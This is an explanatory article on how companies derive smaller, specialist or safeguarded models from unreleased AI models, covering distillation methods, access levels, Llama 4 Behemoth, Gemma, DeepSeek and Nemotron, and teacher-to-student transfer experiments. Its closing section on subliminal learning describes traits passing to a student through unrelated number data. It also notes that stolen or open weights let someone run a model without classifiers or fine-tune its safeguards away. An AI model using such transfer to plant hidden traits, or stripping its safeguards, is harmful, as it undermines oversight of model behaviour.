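# Releasing Specialised or Limited Models Derived from an Unreleased General AI Model, and Who Gets Access

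## How one AI model is made from another, and what it means to hold a model back

A company that trains a powerful AI model can keep it for its own staff and give the public something made from it, such as a smaller model trained to imitate it, a version tuned for one profession, a version that lacks a dangerous skill, or the same model behind filters. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, describes a growing number of systems inside corporate laboratories that are far more capable than anything the public can use.

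A *held-back model* is a trained model that its developer uses but does not offer to the public, or offers only to a few chosen users. A *derived model* is a model made from another model's weights or outputs. Companies often derive models from the ones they hold back, but they also hold back models without deriving others from them, and anyone can derive a model from one that is free to download.

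### Weights and the stages of training

A language model consists mostly of its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a weight as the strength of a connection between two nodes in a network. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it.

The network works on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Users normally get only the picked tokens, while the developer can see all the probabilities at every position. Copying methods that need those probabilities are therefore normally available only to the developer.

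*Pretraining* comes first and costs the most. Developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, to produce a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is unrefined. *Post-training* makes the base model useful by training it on chosen examples and by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones (reinforcement learning). *Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of data or tasks. Bengio and colleagues give the example of training a general model further on radiological images. They put the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Deriving a second model from the first is usually far cheaper, which is much of why derived models exist.

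### Three forms of distillation

*Distillation* trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In the formulas below, $p$ stands for the teacher's probabilities, $q$ for the student's, $x$ for the prompt and $y_n$ for the token at position $n$ of the answer.

The oldest of the three forms matches the teacher's probabilities directly. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, started from the observation that a model's wrong answers carry information. An image classifier may give a picture of a BMW only a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but that chance is still many times larger than the chance it gives to a carrot. A student trained only on correct labels gets none of this. So they trained the student on the teacher's full list of probabilities, and softened the list first with a *temperature* $T$, which divides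 the network's raw scores $z_i$ before the usual conversion into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T = 1$ this is the ordinary output. Higher values flatten the list, so that small probabilities count for more in training. The student trains at the same temperature and goes back to $T = 1$ for use. The quantity to minimise is the *forward KL divergence* (after Kullback and Leibler), a measure of how far the student's list lies from the teacher's:

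$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and training averages it over all positions in the text. Hinton and colleagues wrote their loss as a cross-entropy, which differs from this only by a constant, because the teacher does not change.

The first test in "Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" used handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training data. After one correction to its bias against 3s, it still recognised 98.6% of those in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network produced for images of other digits.

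Another form needs no probabilities at all. The teacher writes answers and the student trains on them as if they were ordinary text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, introduced it for machine translation. The loss is the cross-entropy on the teacher's text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{n} \log q(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}), \qquad y \text{ written by the teacher}$$

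Each term is large when the student gave a low probability to the token the teacher produced. The procedure involves little more than running the teacher over a set of prompts, saving its outputs, and fine-tuning the student on them. Kim and Rush's student translated ten times faster than its teacher with little loss of quality.

Both methods share a weakness. The student practises on text that somebody else wrote, and in use it has to continue its own. One early slip puts it in a position that its training never covered, and the errors build up from there. *On-policy distillation* deals with this by having the student write the text and the teacher score each token of it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, tested the idea on summarising, translation and arithmetic, and found gains over the starting student of roughly 1.7 to 2.1 times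 those from the older methods. The version now in wide use minimises the *reverse* KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\Big[\sum_{n} \log q(y_n \mid x, y_{<n}) - \log p(y_n \mid x, y_{<n})\Big]$$

The expectation is over answers $y$ that the student produces. Using the student's own text and reversing the divergence are separate choices. Agarwal and colleagues tried the divergence in both directions and found that the better direction depended on the task.

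Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a practical guide from an AI company, describes how to train a student model using a teacher model. The student writes an answer, and the teacher processes it in a single pass to compute the probability it would have given each token. The difference between the student's and teacher's log-probabilities for each token becomes a penalty, which a reinforcement-learning update uses to adjust the student. In one example, the student treated a riddle about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning received heavy penalties, but the wrong final answer received almost none because it was predictable from the preceding text.

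Learning from such detailed feedback takes little compute. Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, for a student model that had already been through ordinary distillation. Reinforcement learning, which gives one verdict per answer, brought the student's score on a set of competition mathematics problems to 67.6%, using 17,920 hours of chip time. Using on-policy distillation instead brought it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

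### A worked example

Suppose the vocabulary has three words, and the text so far is "Tomorrow we expect". The teacher gives *rain* 0.7, *snow* 0.2 and *hail* 0.1. The student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With natural logarithms the divergences come out in units called nats:

| Word | Teacher $p$ | Student $q$ | Forward: $p \ln(p/q)$ | Reverse: $q \ln(q/p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2355 | −0.1682 |
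| snow | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.0811 | 0.1216 |
| hail | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.0693 | 0.1386 |
| Total | 1.0 | 1.0 | **0.085** | **0.092** |

A temperature of 2 would soften the teacher's list to about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20.

A student that trains on text alone never gets the teacher's column of probabilities. If the teacher writes *rain*, the student's loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69; if the teacher writes *hail*, the loss is −ln 0.2, or 1.61. Over many samples the loss averages 0.887, which is the teacher's own unpredictability (0.802) plus the forward KL (0.085). Text training therefore has the same target as probability matching, but it needs many samples to convey what the column gives at once.

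In on-policy distillation, the student generates the text. When it writes *hail*, the penalty is ln 0.2 − ln 0.1, or 0.69, because it uses the word twice as often as the teacher would. When it writes *rain*, the penalty is −0.34, which acts as a reward, so the student learns to write *rain* more often. The average penalty over the words the student writes is the reverse KL, 0.092.

With numbers this close, the two directions hardly differ. The gap grows when the student nearly drops one of the teacher's options. If the student's probabilities are 0.78, 0.21 and 0.01, so that it rarely produces *hail*, forward KL rises to 0.145 while reverse KL falls to 0.072. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that, in general, forward KL penalises the student for giving a low probability to any token that is likely under the teacher, whereas reverse KL penalises it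 for producing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher and takes no account of tokens the student never produces. A small student trained with forward KL tends to spread its probability too thinly across everything the teacher might produce. Training with reverse KL tends to make it good at a few of the things the teacher does, but less varied.

### Who can use which method

Matching probabilities in full requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. On-policy distillation can use fewer. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses only the 16 top-ranked tokens at each position, and Thinking Machines uses one probability for each token the student wrote. Either way, someone has to run the teacher on the student's text and read its probabilities. The teacher's owner can do that, as can anyone who has downloaded its weights. It also helps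 if both models split text into the same tokens, because otherwise their lists of probabilities don't line up.

Outsiders usually get a model's text but not its probabilities. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling under this limit, treats it as normal for proprietary models such as GPT-5 or Claude, and treats training on the teacher model's text as the standard way to distil them.

Withholding a model's probabilities makes copying it harder but does not prevent it, since text can also support a kind of on-policy training. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a separate network to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that this network scored highly. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat and one student was an open Qwen model with 14 billion weights. An automated judge of chat answers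 gave the teacher 51.7 and the untrained student 50.0. Plain text training raised the student's score to 50.6, and the new method raised it to 52.1. These scores are weak evidence about harder skills, because the student started only 1.7 points behind the teacher. But the new method beat plain text training across five students and four sets of questions.

A teacher does not have to be bigger than its student. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that many leading developers now train several specialists from one base model, for instance in mathematics, code and agentic work, and then distil them all into a single student of the same size. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra had more than ten such teachers. Many unreleased models are intermediate products like these, which nobody meant to sell.

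### Five ways to give the public less than the whole model

A company that wants to release less than it has can choose among roughly five routes, and can combine them.

A developer can distil a large model into a smaller student, as Meta did with Llama 4 Behemoth as the teacher. The student costs less to run but usually loses some ability, and the developer can only find out which abilities, and how much, by testing it.

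A developer can make a specialist by fine-tuning a copy of the general model. The copy starts with the general model's abilities, so a model specialised in medicine may still write decent code unless someone deliberately prevents it. Fine-tuning can also weaken abilities by accident. When Thinking Machines trained a model on the company's internal documents, the model got worse at following instructions, and the company repaired the damage by distilling from the version from before the fine-tuning.

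A developer can train a model to lack a skill. *Capability removal* covers any training method with that aim, from filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data to training the skill away afterwards. A model pretrained from scratch on filtered data is not strictly a derived model, even if its developer also has an unfiltered one, because neither was made from the other.

A developer can run the same weights with *safeguards*, meaning refusal training, account rules, monitoring and *classifiers*, which are separate models that flag requests or answers on restricted subjects. In the best-known case, Anthropic offers one model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and to selected partners as Claude Mythos 5.

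A developer can also sell a product that uses the model without giving customers direct access to it. Solaiman (2023) noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* that the public may have access to an otherwise closed system only through a commercial application. For example, a company might use its best model to sort insurance claims or suggest drug candidates. Customers would receive the results but could not query the model themselves.

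Only the smaller student, the specialist and the model without the skill are new models with their own weights. Safeguards and products are built around an existing model, although refusal training is a partial exception because it changes the weights. A prompt cannot bring out a skill the model never acquired. If the model has the skill and a classifier blocks its use, the protection depends on the classifier, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without it. A company can loosen a classifier for a trusted customer in an afternoon, but it cannot add a missing skill that quickly.

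### Never released, released late, released to a few

"Held back" covers three situations that news reports tend to run together.

Companies sometimes use a model internally without releasing it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026, in a report on the risks of its own systems. Staff used Model 2 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and the company said it had no current plans to release the model, though that could change. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) also thought it plausible that the model was specialised for internal tasks, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors.

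Other models are released late. In 2025 an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on International Mathematical Olympiad problems. According to Acharya and Delaney, the company intended to withhold it for months, even as it launched GPT-5. In August 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its work on another model, Astra, because of its possible hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company had promised to release Astra eventually, and the model was in public use within months.

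Practical work, as well as danger, can delay a model's release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, lists the work needed to release a trained model: classifiers, user interfaces, secure set-ups with cloud partners, legal and press work, and extra training for things like slide design that the company's own researchers do not need. Meanwhile, the developer can already use the model for its own work, including AI research. This is called *internal deployment*, and some of it happens before almost every release.

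Finally, a company may release a model to only a few users. In 2026, Anthropic gave certain customers access to Claude Mythos Preview without making it generally available, and also used it heavily in-house. In a *trusted access* programme, a company vets users and gives approved users access to a model, or a setting of a model, that the public cannot use.

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, gradually. The company published four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest and ending with the full model, while it and outside partners studied possible misuse.

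### Levels of access

How much a release gives away depends on the form people get the model in. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of seven levels, and Solaiman's remark about commercial applications suggests an eighth, the finished product. An *API* (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the company's servers. The last column follows from what the distillation methods require.

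| Level | What outsiders can do | Example | What they could train a student on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully open | Download weights, data and code, and use them freely | GPT-J (EleutherAI) | Probabilities and text |
| Open with restrictions | Download weights, data and code under a limiting licence | BLOOM (BigScience) | Probabilities and text |
| Open-weight | Download the weights, run and alter the model | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 | Probabilities and text |
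| API with fine-tuning | Adapt the model on the company's servers | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Usually text only |
| API | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) | Usually text only |
| Hosted | Use the model in one particular app | Midjourney v7 | Whatever the app returns |
| Finished product | Use a service with the model somewhere inside it | A claims-sorting service | The product's results |
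| Fully closed | Nothing | Flamingo (Google) | Nothing |

The biggest step on this scale is between an API and an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone may download. A company can quickly change an API's filters or cut off a customer, but it cannot recall weights, and anyone who has them can fine-tune the safeguards away. For this reason, most held-back models that have a public counterpart are available through an API or an app.

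Vetting can apply at almost any level of access. A company may restrict an API to approved customers, or share weights only with approved researchers. Solaiman warns that the restriction is unreliable for weights, because recipients can pass them on. In 2022, for example, Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

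## Large teacher models that stayed inside the company: Llama 4 Behemoth and the teachers of Gemma

In April 2025 Meta released two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick. It also described Llama 4 Behemoth, a model several times larger that it had used as a teacher but did not release. Google has made open-weight Gemma models in much the same way, but without naming the teacher. Anyone can download the student models, but outsiders know the teachers only from what Meta and Google have written about them.

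### Behemoth and Maverick

All three Llama 4 models are *mixtures of experts*, networks with many parallel blocks in which each token passes through only a few. The total number of weights determines how much memory such a model needs, and the number active for each token determines the calculation per token. According to Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Behemoth had nearly two trillion weights, with 288 billion active. Maverick has 400 billion, with 17 billion active, so it needs about a seventeenth of the calculation per token and fits on a single server.

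Meta trained Maverick on Behemoth's probabilities during pretraining, while Behemoth was still in training itself. Meta called this *codistillation* and said it saved compute. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model on a token takes two operations per active weight, and training it on the token takes six. Running Behemoth on a token therefore takes nearly six times as much compute as training Maverick on it. But Meta had to run Behemoth on most of Maverick's training text anyway to train Behemoth, and the same pass could supply Maverick's targets. Meta ran Behemoth separately only on data it had added for Maverick.

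At each position, Maverick trained on both the token that came next in the text (the *hard target*) and Behemoth's probabilities for the next token (the *soft target*). The loss combined the two in a proportion that changed during training. Meta called this loss novel but gave no formula or schedule for it and did not explain why the proportion changed. A plausible reason is that a teacher still in training predicts badly at first and improves later, so it would make sense to rely more on the real text early on.

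As far as Meta described it, Maverick was distilled from Behemoth only during pretraining. Maverick then had its own post-training, with light fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a last round of training on preferred answers. Meta credited distillation from Behemoth for the quality of both released models, Maverick and Scout, but explained the procedure only for Maverick, so it is unclear how much of this applies to Scout.

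Meta claimed "substantial quality improvements" for Maverick, the student model, but gave no figures for them. It reported that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a range of benchmarks and roughly matched the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 on reasoning and coding with less than half the active weights. These results don't show how much Behemoth contributed as the teacher. To measure that, Meta would have had to train a second Maverick without Behemoth and publish both sets of scores.

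Meta said it did not release Behemoth in April 2025 because training had not finished, though it already claimed that the model beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests. Nine months later, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a survey of the family, still listed Behemoth only as a previewed teacher model. According to *llama 4*, a page of notes on a personal website, Meta abandoned the model before release because it performed poorly.

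That is one secondhand account, and Meta's own benchmark claims count against it. But a model can beat its rivals on several chosen tests and still disappoint its makers overall. If the account is right, Behemoth is a poor example of a company keeping its best model for itself, because Meta had already finished using it as a teacher and it did not seem good enough to release.

### Gemma and its unnamed teachers

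Gemma is Google DeepMind's family of small open-weight models, which the company designs alongside its closed Gemini models. *Gemma 2* (2024), the paper on the second generation, includes a controlled comparison of training with and without a teacher, which Meta's announcement lacks. The Gemma team trained a model with 2 billion weights twice on 500 billion tokens, once in the ordinary way and once on the probabilities of a teacher with 7 billion weights. The average score on three benchmarks was 60.3 without the teacher and 67.7 with it.

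The team also tested whether the benefit shrinks as the student gets bigger, again using a teacher with 7 billion weights. It measured *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that would match the model's uncertainty, so lower is better.

| Student's weights | Perplexity without a teacher | Perplexity with a teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 23 | 21 |
| 400 million | 19 | 17 |
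| 1 billion | 17 | 15 |

The gain held steady, at least up to a student one-seventh the size of its teacher.

The released models are weaker evidence that distillation works. The second-generation 2-billion-parameter model averaged 48.7 across the full set of benchmarks, against 44.2 for its predecessor, despite training on fewer tokens. The team had also changed the network's design, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from distillation, though the team took it as confirmation that distillation works.

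The team used a teacher more to make up for a shortage of text than a shortage of chips. Small models keep improving with more training, but very slowly. Google trained its students on more than 50 times the amount of text that theory recommends for their size, and used the teacher's richer signal to simulate training on even more. It trained the largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion weights, without a teacher, and released that model too. The team mentions in passing a "target distillation from 27B to 9B". This suggests that the 9-billion model's teacher was the same size as the released 27-billion model, and it may have been that model. If so, Google released both the teacher and the student.

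*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) covers the next generation, which came in four sizes from 1 to 27 billion weights. Google trained all four by distillation, including the largest, so the teacher was no longer among the released models.

In pretraining, a Gemma 3 student learns to match a shortened list of its teacher's probabilities. At each position, Google draws 256 tokens at random, weighted by the teacher's probabilities. It sets the probabilities of all other tokens to zero and rescales the remaining 256 so that they add up to one. A full list would cover Gemma 3's vocabulary of about 262,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 14 trillion tokens, so storing a full list for each at two bytes per number would take more than seven million terabytes. *Let the Data Decide* (2026), a paper on the same style of training, cites the burden of storing and moving full lists as its reason for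 keeping only the teacher's top-ranked tokens.

Suppose a teacher model gives *rain* a probability of 0.7, *snow* 0.2 and *hail* 0.1, and only two of these words are sampled for the student. If the sample is *rain* and *snow*, their probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, so the student's targets are 0.78 for *rain*, 0.22 for *snow* and 0 for *hail*. Other samples will sometimes include *hail*. If the rule were to keep the two most probable words, *hail* would be dropped every time and the student would never learn that it was possible.

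For post-training, the team writes that it used "a large IT teacher", meaning one already tuned to follow instructions, together with reinforcement learning. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3*, a post for developers, adds only that the process also involved merging models. Google does not give the teacher's name, size or training data, or say whether the same teacher was used in both pre-training and post-training or ever became a product. The obvious guess is that the teacher was a Gemini model, because Gemma 3 splits text into tokens exactly as Gemini 2.0 does, which would allow the teacher's and student's token probabilities to be compared directly.

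Earlier research had often found that small students learn better from smaller teachers. The Gemma team tested this by training a student with a small teacher and with a large one, for different lengths of time. The student learned better from the small teacher in short runs and from the large one in long runs. The team suspects that earlier studies stopped too soon, when a weak teacher's vaguer predictions still help by keeping the student from fitting its data too closely. This gives a company that trains on trillions of tokens a reason to use a teacher too large to be a practical product.

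Whichever model taught it, Gemma 3's largest public model did nearly as well in mathematics as Gemini 2.0 Pro, Google's strongest closed model in the comparison, but much worse on short factual questions. It scored 89.0 against 91.8 on a standard set of competition mathematics problems, and 10.0 against 44.3 on the factual questions.

Having stronger models in-house also affected how Google tested Gemma 3 for danger. The team reasoned that a thorough evaluation of a more capable model often gives enough assurance about a less capable one. It therefore ran a shortened set of tests and kept the deeper ones for areas of particular concern, such as knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons, where it rated the models' knowledge as low. Outsiders cannot check the evaluation of the more capable model when they do not know which model Google had in mind.

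Google disclosed even less in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026), which describes pretraining and post-training as similar to Gemma 3's and mentions neither a teacher nor distillation. Hugging Face reasonably inferred from the similarity that some distillation took place, but the report does not confirm it. The new models are much better. The largest, with 31 billion weights, scored 89.2 on a 2026 mathematics competition where Gemma 3's largest scored 20.8. Google also added a mode in which the model reasons at length before it answers, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from a teacher, if there was one. The Apache 2.0 licence lets people use and modify the weights freely.

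### What a teacher saves

The clearest argument for distillation is that it saves money, and people usually cite the Qwen3 comparison, in which on-policy distillation beat reinforcement learning while using about a tenth of the chip hours. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba made six smaller models, with between 0.6 and 30 billion weights, from two larger teachers. The smaller models first trained on answers the teachers had written, some with visible reasoning and some without, and then went through on-policy distillation.

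The one-tenth figure, from 2025, leaves out the largest cost, which is training the teacher. That often involves the same expensive reinforcement learning that the student avoids. A company that already has a strong model and wants several cheaper ones does save money, because it pays for the teacher once and uses it six times. A company that has to train the teacher first would not save nine-tenths of the total cost.

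Newer results still favour distillation, though by a smaller margin. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tests a variant of on-policy distillation on a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion weights. The teacher had 8 billion weights and had already been trained on the task with reinforcement learning. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the student's average score rose from 10 to above 41 within 150 training updates. A student trained with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, had reached about 25 by then and 35 after 240 updates. The distilled student scored higher with fewer updates, but updates are not chip hours, so this result does not replace the one-tenth figure.

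In the same experiments, ordinary on-policy distillation on a set of logic puzzles helped at first, then the student's performance collapsed midway through training. The student recovered but stayed below its teacher. The new variant avoided the collapse, and a student with 0.6 billion weights outperformed a teacher with 8 billion.

The strongest available model is not always the best teacher, so a company's largest unreleased model may not be its most useful one. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert reports that the leading fully open projects have struggled to switch to the strongest models for their reasoning data, and that a smaller model nobody expected often works best. This does not conflict with the Gemma team's finding, because Lambert is discussing training on text written by the teacher, while the Gemma team matched the teacher's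 probabilities over very long runs.

### Specialists merged into one released model

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and the chipmaker NVIDIA have done the reverse, merging same-sized specialist models into a general model that they release.

NVIDIA explains in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that it is easier to train a separate copy of a model on each subject and combine the results afterwards than to use reinforcement learning on many subjects at once. Training on many subjects together gives each one only a small share of every batch. As subjects are added, the signal for each gets weaker and the balance between them gets harder to maintain.

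*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the process for a general model with 1.6 trillion weights and a smaller version with 284 billion. DeepSeek trained each specialist with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, using prompts and rewards from its field. It also trained separate specialists for different amounts of reasoning, from quick replies to maximum effort. DeepSeek then used more than ten teachers to train one student by on-policy distillation, with the mathematics specialist scoring mathematics and the coding specialist scoring code. This replaced the mixed reinforcement learning stage DeepSeek had used for its previous model.

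Google samples 256 probabilities per position, while DeepSeek uses all of them, about 128,000. Saving that many numbers for every teacher was infeasible, so DeepSeek saves the teacher's last internal state at each position, which is 7,168 numbers for the larger model, and recomputes the full list from it during the student's training. It also sorts the training examples by teacher so that the machines don't have to hold all the teachers' final layers in memory at once.

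NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion weights, and it learned from its specialists in two rounds. After the first merge NVIDIA trained new specialists from the improved student, kept some of the old ones, and merged again. Among the teachers were specialists in software engineering, office work, web search and resisting malicious instructions hidden in documents. The company published what share of each teacher's lead the student recovered:

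| Test | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of the lead recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 (computer tasks by typed command) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPVal (office and professional work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| OmniScience (not inventing answers) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| BrowseComp (difficult web searches) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
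| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| HLE (expert-level exam questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

The student beat its specialist on the first test, perhaps because what it learned from office work helped with data tasks, but it learned very little on the last. NVIDIA explains that the teacher can only score what the student writes, so it can make a good step more common if the student already produces that step now and then. The reasoning teacher was ahead because it had trained further on a large set of worked solutions that the student had never seen, many of them from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The student rarely wrote anything like those solutions, so the teacher had little to reward.

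A test of a short warm-up supports this reading. Before the merge, NVIDIA lightly fine-tuned the student on the kind of data its teachers had trained on. The warm-up raised the student's score from 35.3 to 46.7 on office work and from 33.0 to 44.4 on web search. On the exam questions the score only rose from 26.3 to 26.7, so the warm-up did not make up for the missing training.

NVIDIA and DeepSeek disagree about how much of the teacher's output to use. DeepSeek found that scoring only the token the student wrote gives noisy estimates and often makes training unstable. NVIDIA scored only that token, and in its preliminary trials, matching the teacher's probabilities for a longer list of tokens or the whole vocabulary brought no improvement and did consistently worse on some agentic tests. NVIDIA suspects that a teacher's probabilities become unreliable on text it would rarely write, and that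 matching all of them copies the noise. The two companies used different models and data, and NVIDIA treats the question as open.

NVIDIA has since used the method more cautiously. For a newer model, Nemotron 3.5 Super, it merged only four specialists, three of them for images and video. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that some benchmark scores peaked within a few steps and then fell as training continued. In the second of two stages, NVIDIA limited the penalty for any single token to which the teacher gave a very low probability, which made training more stable. NVIDIA skipped the merge for a companion model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning.

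NVIDIA and DeepSeek appear to have kept their specialist models internal. NVIDIA lists four sets of published weights for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*: the base model, the finished model, a compressed copy of the finished model, and the model that graded answers during training. None of these is a specialist teacher. DeepSeek describes training and merging its specialists but doesn't mention releasing them. In NVIDIA's own table, the specialists lead the public model by modest margins, with less than a point for software, 6.6 points for search and 5.4 points for reasoning on the exam questions. NVIDIA also published training data, reinforcement-learning environments and the training recipe, so a well-equipped outsider could try to build similar specialists from the public weights.

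## Experiments on what passes from teacher to student

NVIDIA's figures show how much of each specialist's lead its student recovered, but only for skills the company meant to pass on. Researchers working mostly with smaller models have also measured which skills a student loses and which traits it picks up from data unrelated to those traits.

### Teaching one skill changes the others

Cheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReAD*, distilled a Llama model with 70 billion weights into one with 8 billion. In each run they spent the whole training budget on one of eight skills, such as mathematics, coding or following instructions, and then tested the student on all eight. They did this with 20, 80 and 150 million tokens. The results fill a grid. If $s_j$ is the score on skill $j$, the entry for training on skill $i$ with budget $B$ is

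$$T_{ij}(B) = s_j(\text{student after training on } i) - s_j(\text{student before})$$

Training on any one skill changed the scores on others. With 20 million tokens, these side effects were weak and scattered. Larger budgets improved the target skill further but did more damage to the others. The skills that improved most gained more between 20 and 80 million tokens than between 80 and 150 million. At 150 million tokens, on average, the target skill had gained 4.79 points and the others had lost 1.57.

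The side effects arise because all the skills use the same weights. Suppose training changes the weights by $d$, and $g_j$ is the gradient of the score on skill $j$, the direction in which that score rises fastest. For a small change, the score moves by about $g_j \cdot d$, which is positive when $d$ points partly along $g_j$ and negative when it points partly against it.

Cheng and colleagues' own method splits the budget into 20 steps. After each step it runs quick tests and picks the next mix of skills, with a penalty for losses in skills that the final task needs. It matched the 4.79-point gain and cut the average loss elsewhere to 0.38. Much of the damage is therefore avoidable, but only for a developer that keeps testing skills it is not training. I would trust the losses more than the gains, because the training prompts came from the same benchmarks as the test questions.

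 Cheng and colleagues removed the test items themselves, but a student can still gain from knowing the format.

A student can also acquire a teacher's whole balance of strengths and weaknesses from text alone. In *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied the common situation where a company has questions and correct answers in a field such as chemistry, but no worked reasoning. The company trains a specialist on the answers, and the specialist then writes the reasoning that the student learns from. What that reasoning looks like depends on how the company fine-tunes the specialist, because the data do not determine it.

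The researchers made specialists from Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, in several ways, including full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which freezes the weights and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. They kept only the specialists' complete reasoning that ended in the right answer, and trained identical students on equal amounts of it.

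Across nine specialist-student pairs and 27 evaluations, the specialists' results closely predicted the students', with a rank correlation of 0.957. This held even when the teacher and student came from different model families. Specialists that had kept less general ability produced students that also kept less, even though every answer the students trained on was correct. When the researchers penalised a specialist for drifting from the original model, both it and its student moved along the same trade-off between expertise in the field and general ability. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about a future student by testing the specialist on subjects outside its field.

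### Subliminal learning

In July 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a trait can pass to a student through data with no visible connection to it. They called this *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the procedure:

1. The researchers give the teacher a standing instruction that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time.
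2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of random numbers. In an example from Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the list 192, 437, 362, 144, 711 continues with 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. The researchers fine-tune a student on the remaining lists. It starts from the same model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about cats. Then they ask for its favourite animal in many different wordings.

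The student often names the teacher's animal. In one run by Feng and colleagues on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights, a student trained on 25,800 number lists answered "cat" 87% of the time.

The instruction about cats slightly changes which numbers the teacher is likely to write, mostly at a few positions in each sequence. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compared how likely a model was to write the same text with and without an instruction to prefer owls. On average, five tokens in each sequence accounted for about 67% of the total difference, though the numbers contain no references to owls.

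### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about one small training step. A simplified version of Li, Ying and colleagues' derivation in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) shows how it works.

Let teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small step that lowers some loss $L$, for example a loss that rewards naming owls, so its weights change by $\Delta_T = -\alpha \nabla L(\theta_0)$. Let $J$ be the matrix that records how each output on the number prompts responds to each weight. The teacher's outputs on those prompts then shift by about $J\Delta_T$. The student takes one small step, of size $\eta$, to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's:

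$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

Multiplying the two changes together gives a squared length, which cannot be negative:

$$\Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0, \qquad L(\theta_0 + \Delta_S) - L(\theta_0) \approx -\frac{\eta}{\alpha}\, \lVert J\Delta_T \rVert^2 \le 0$$

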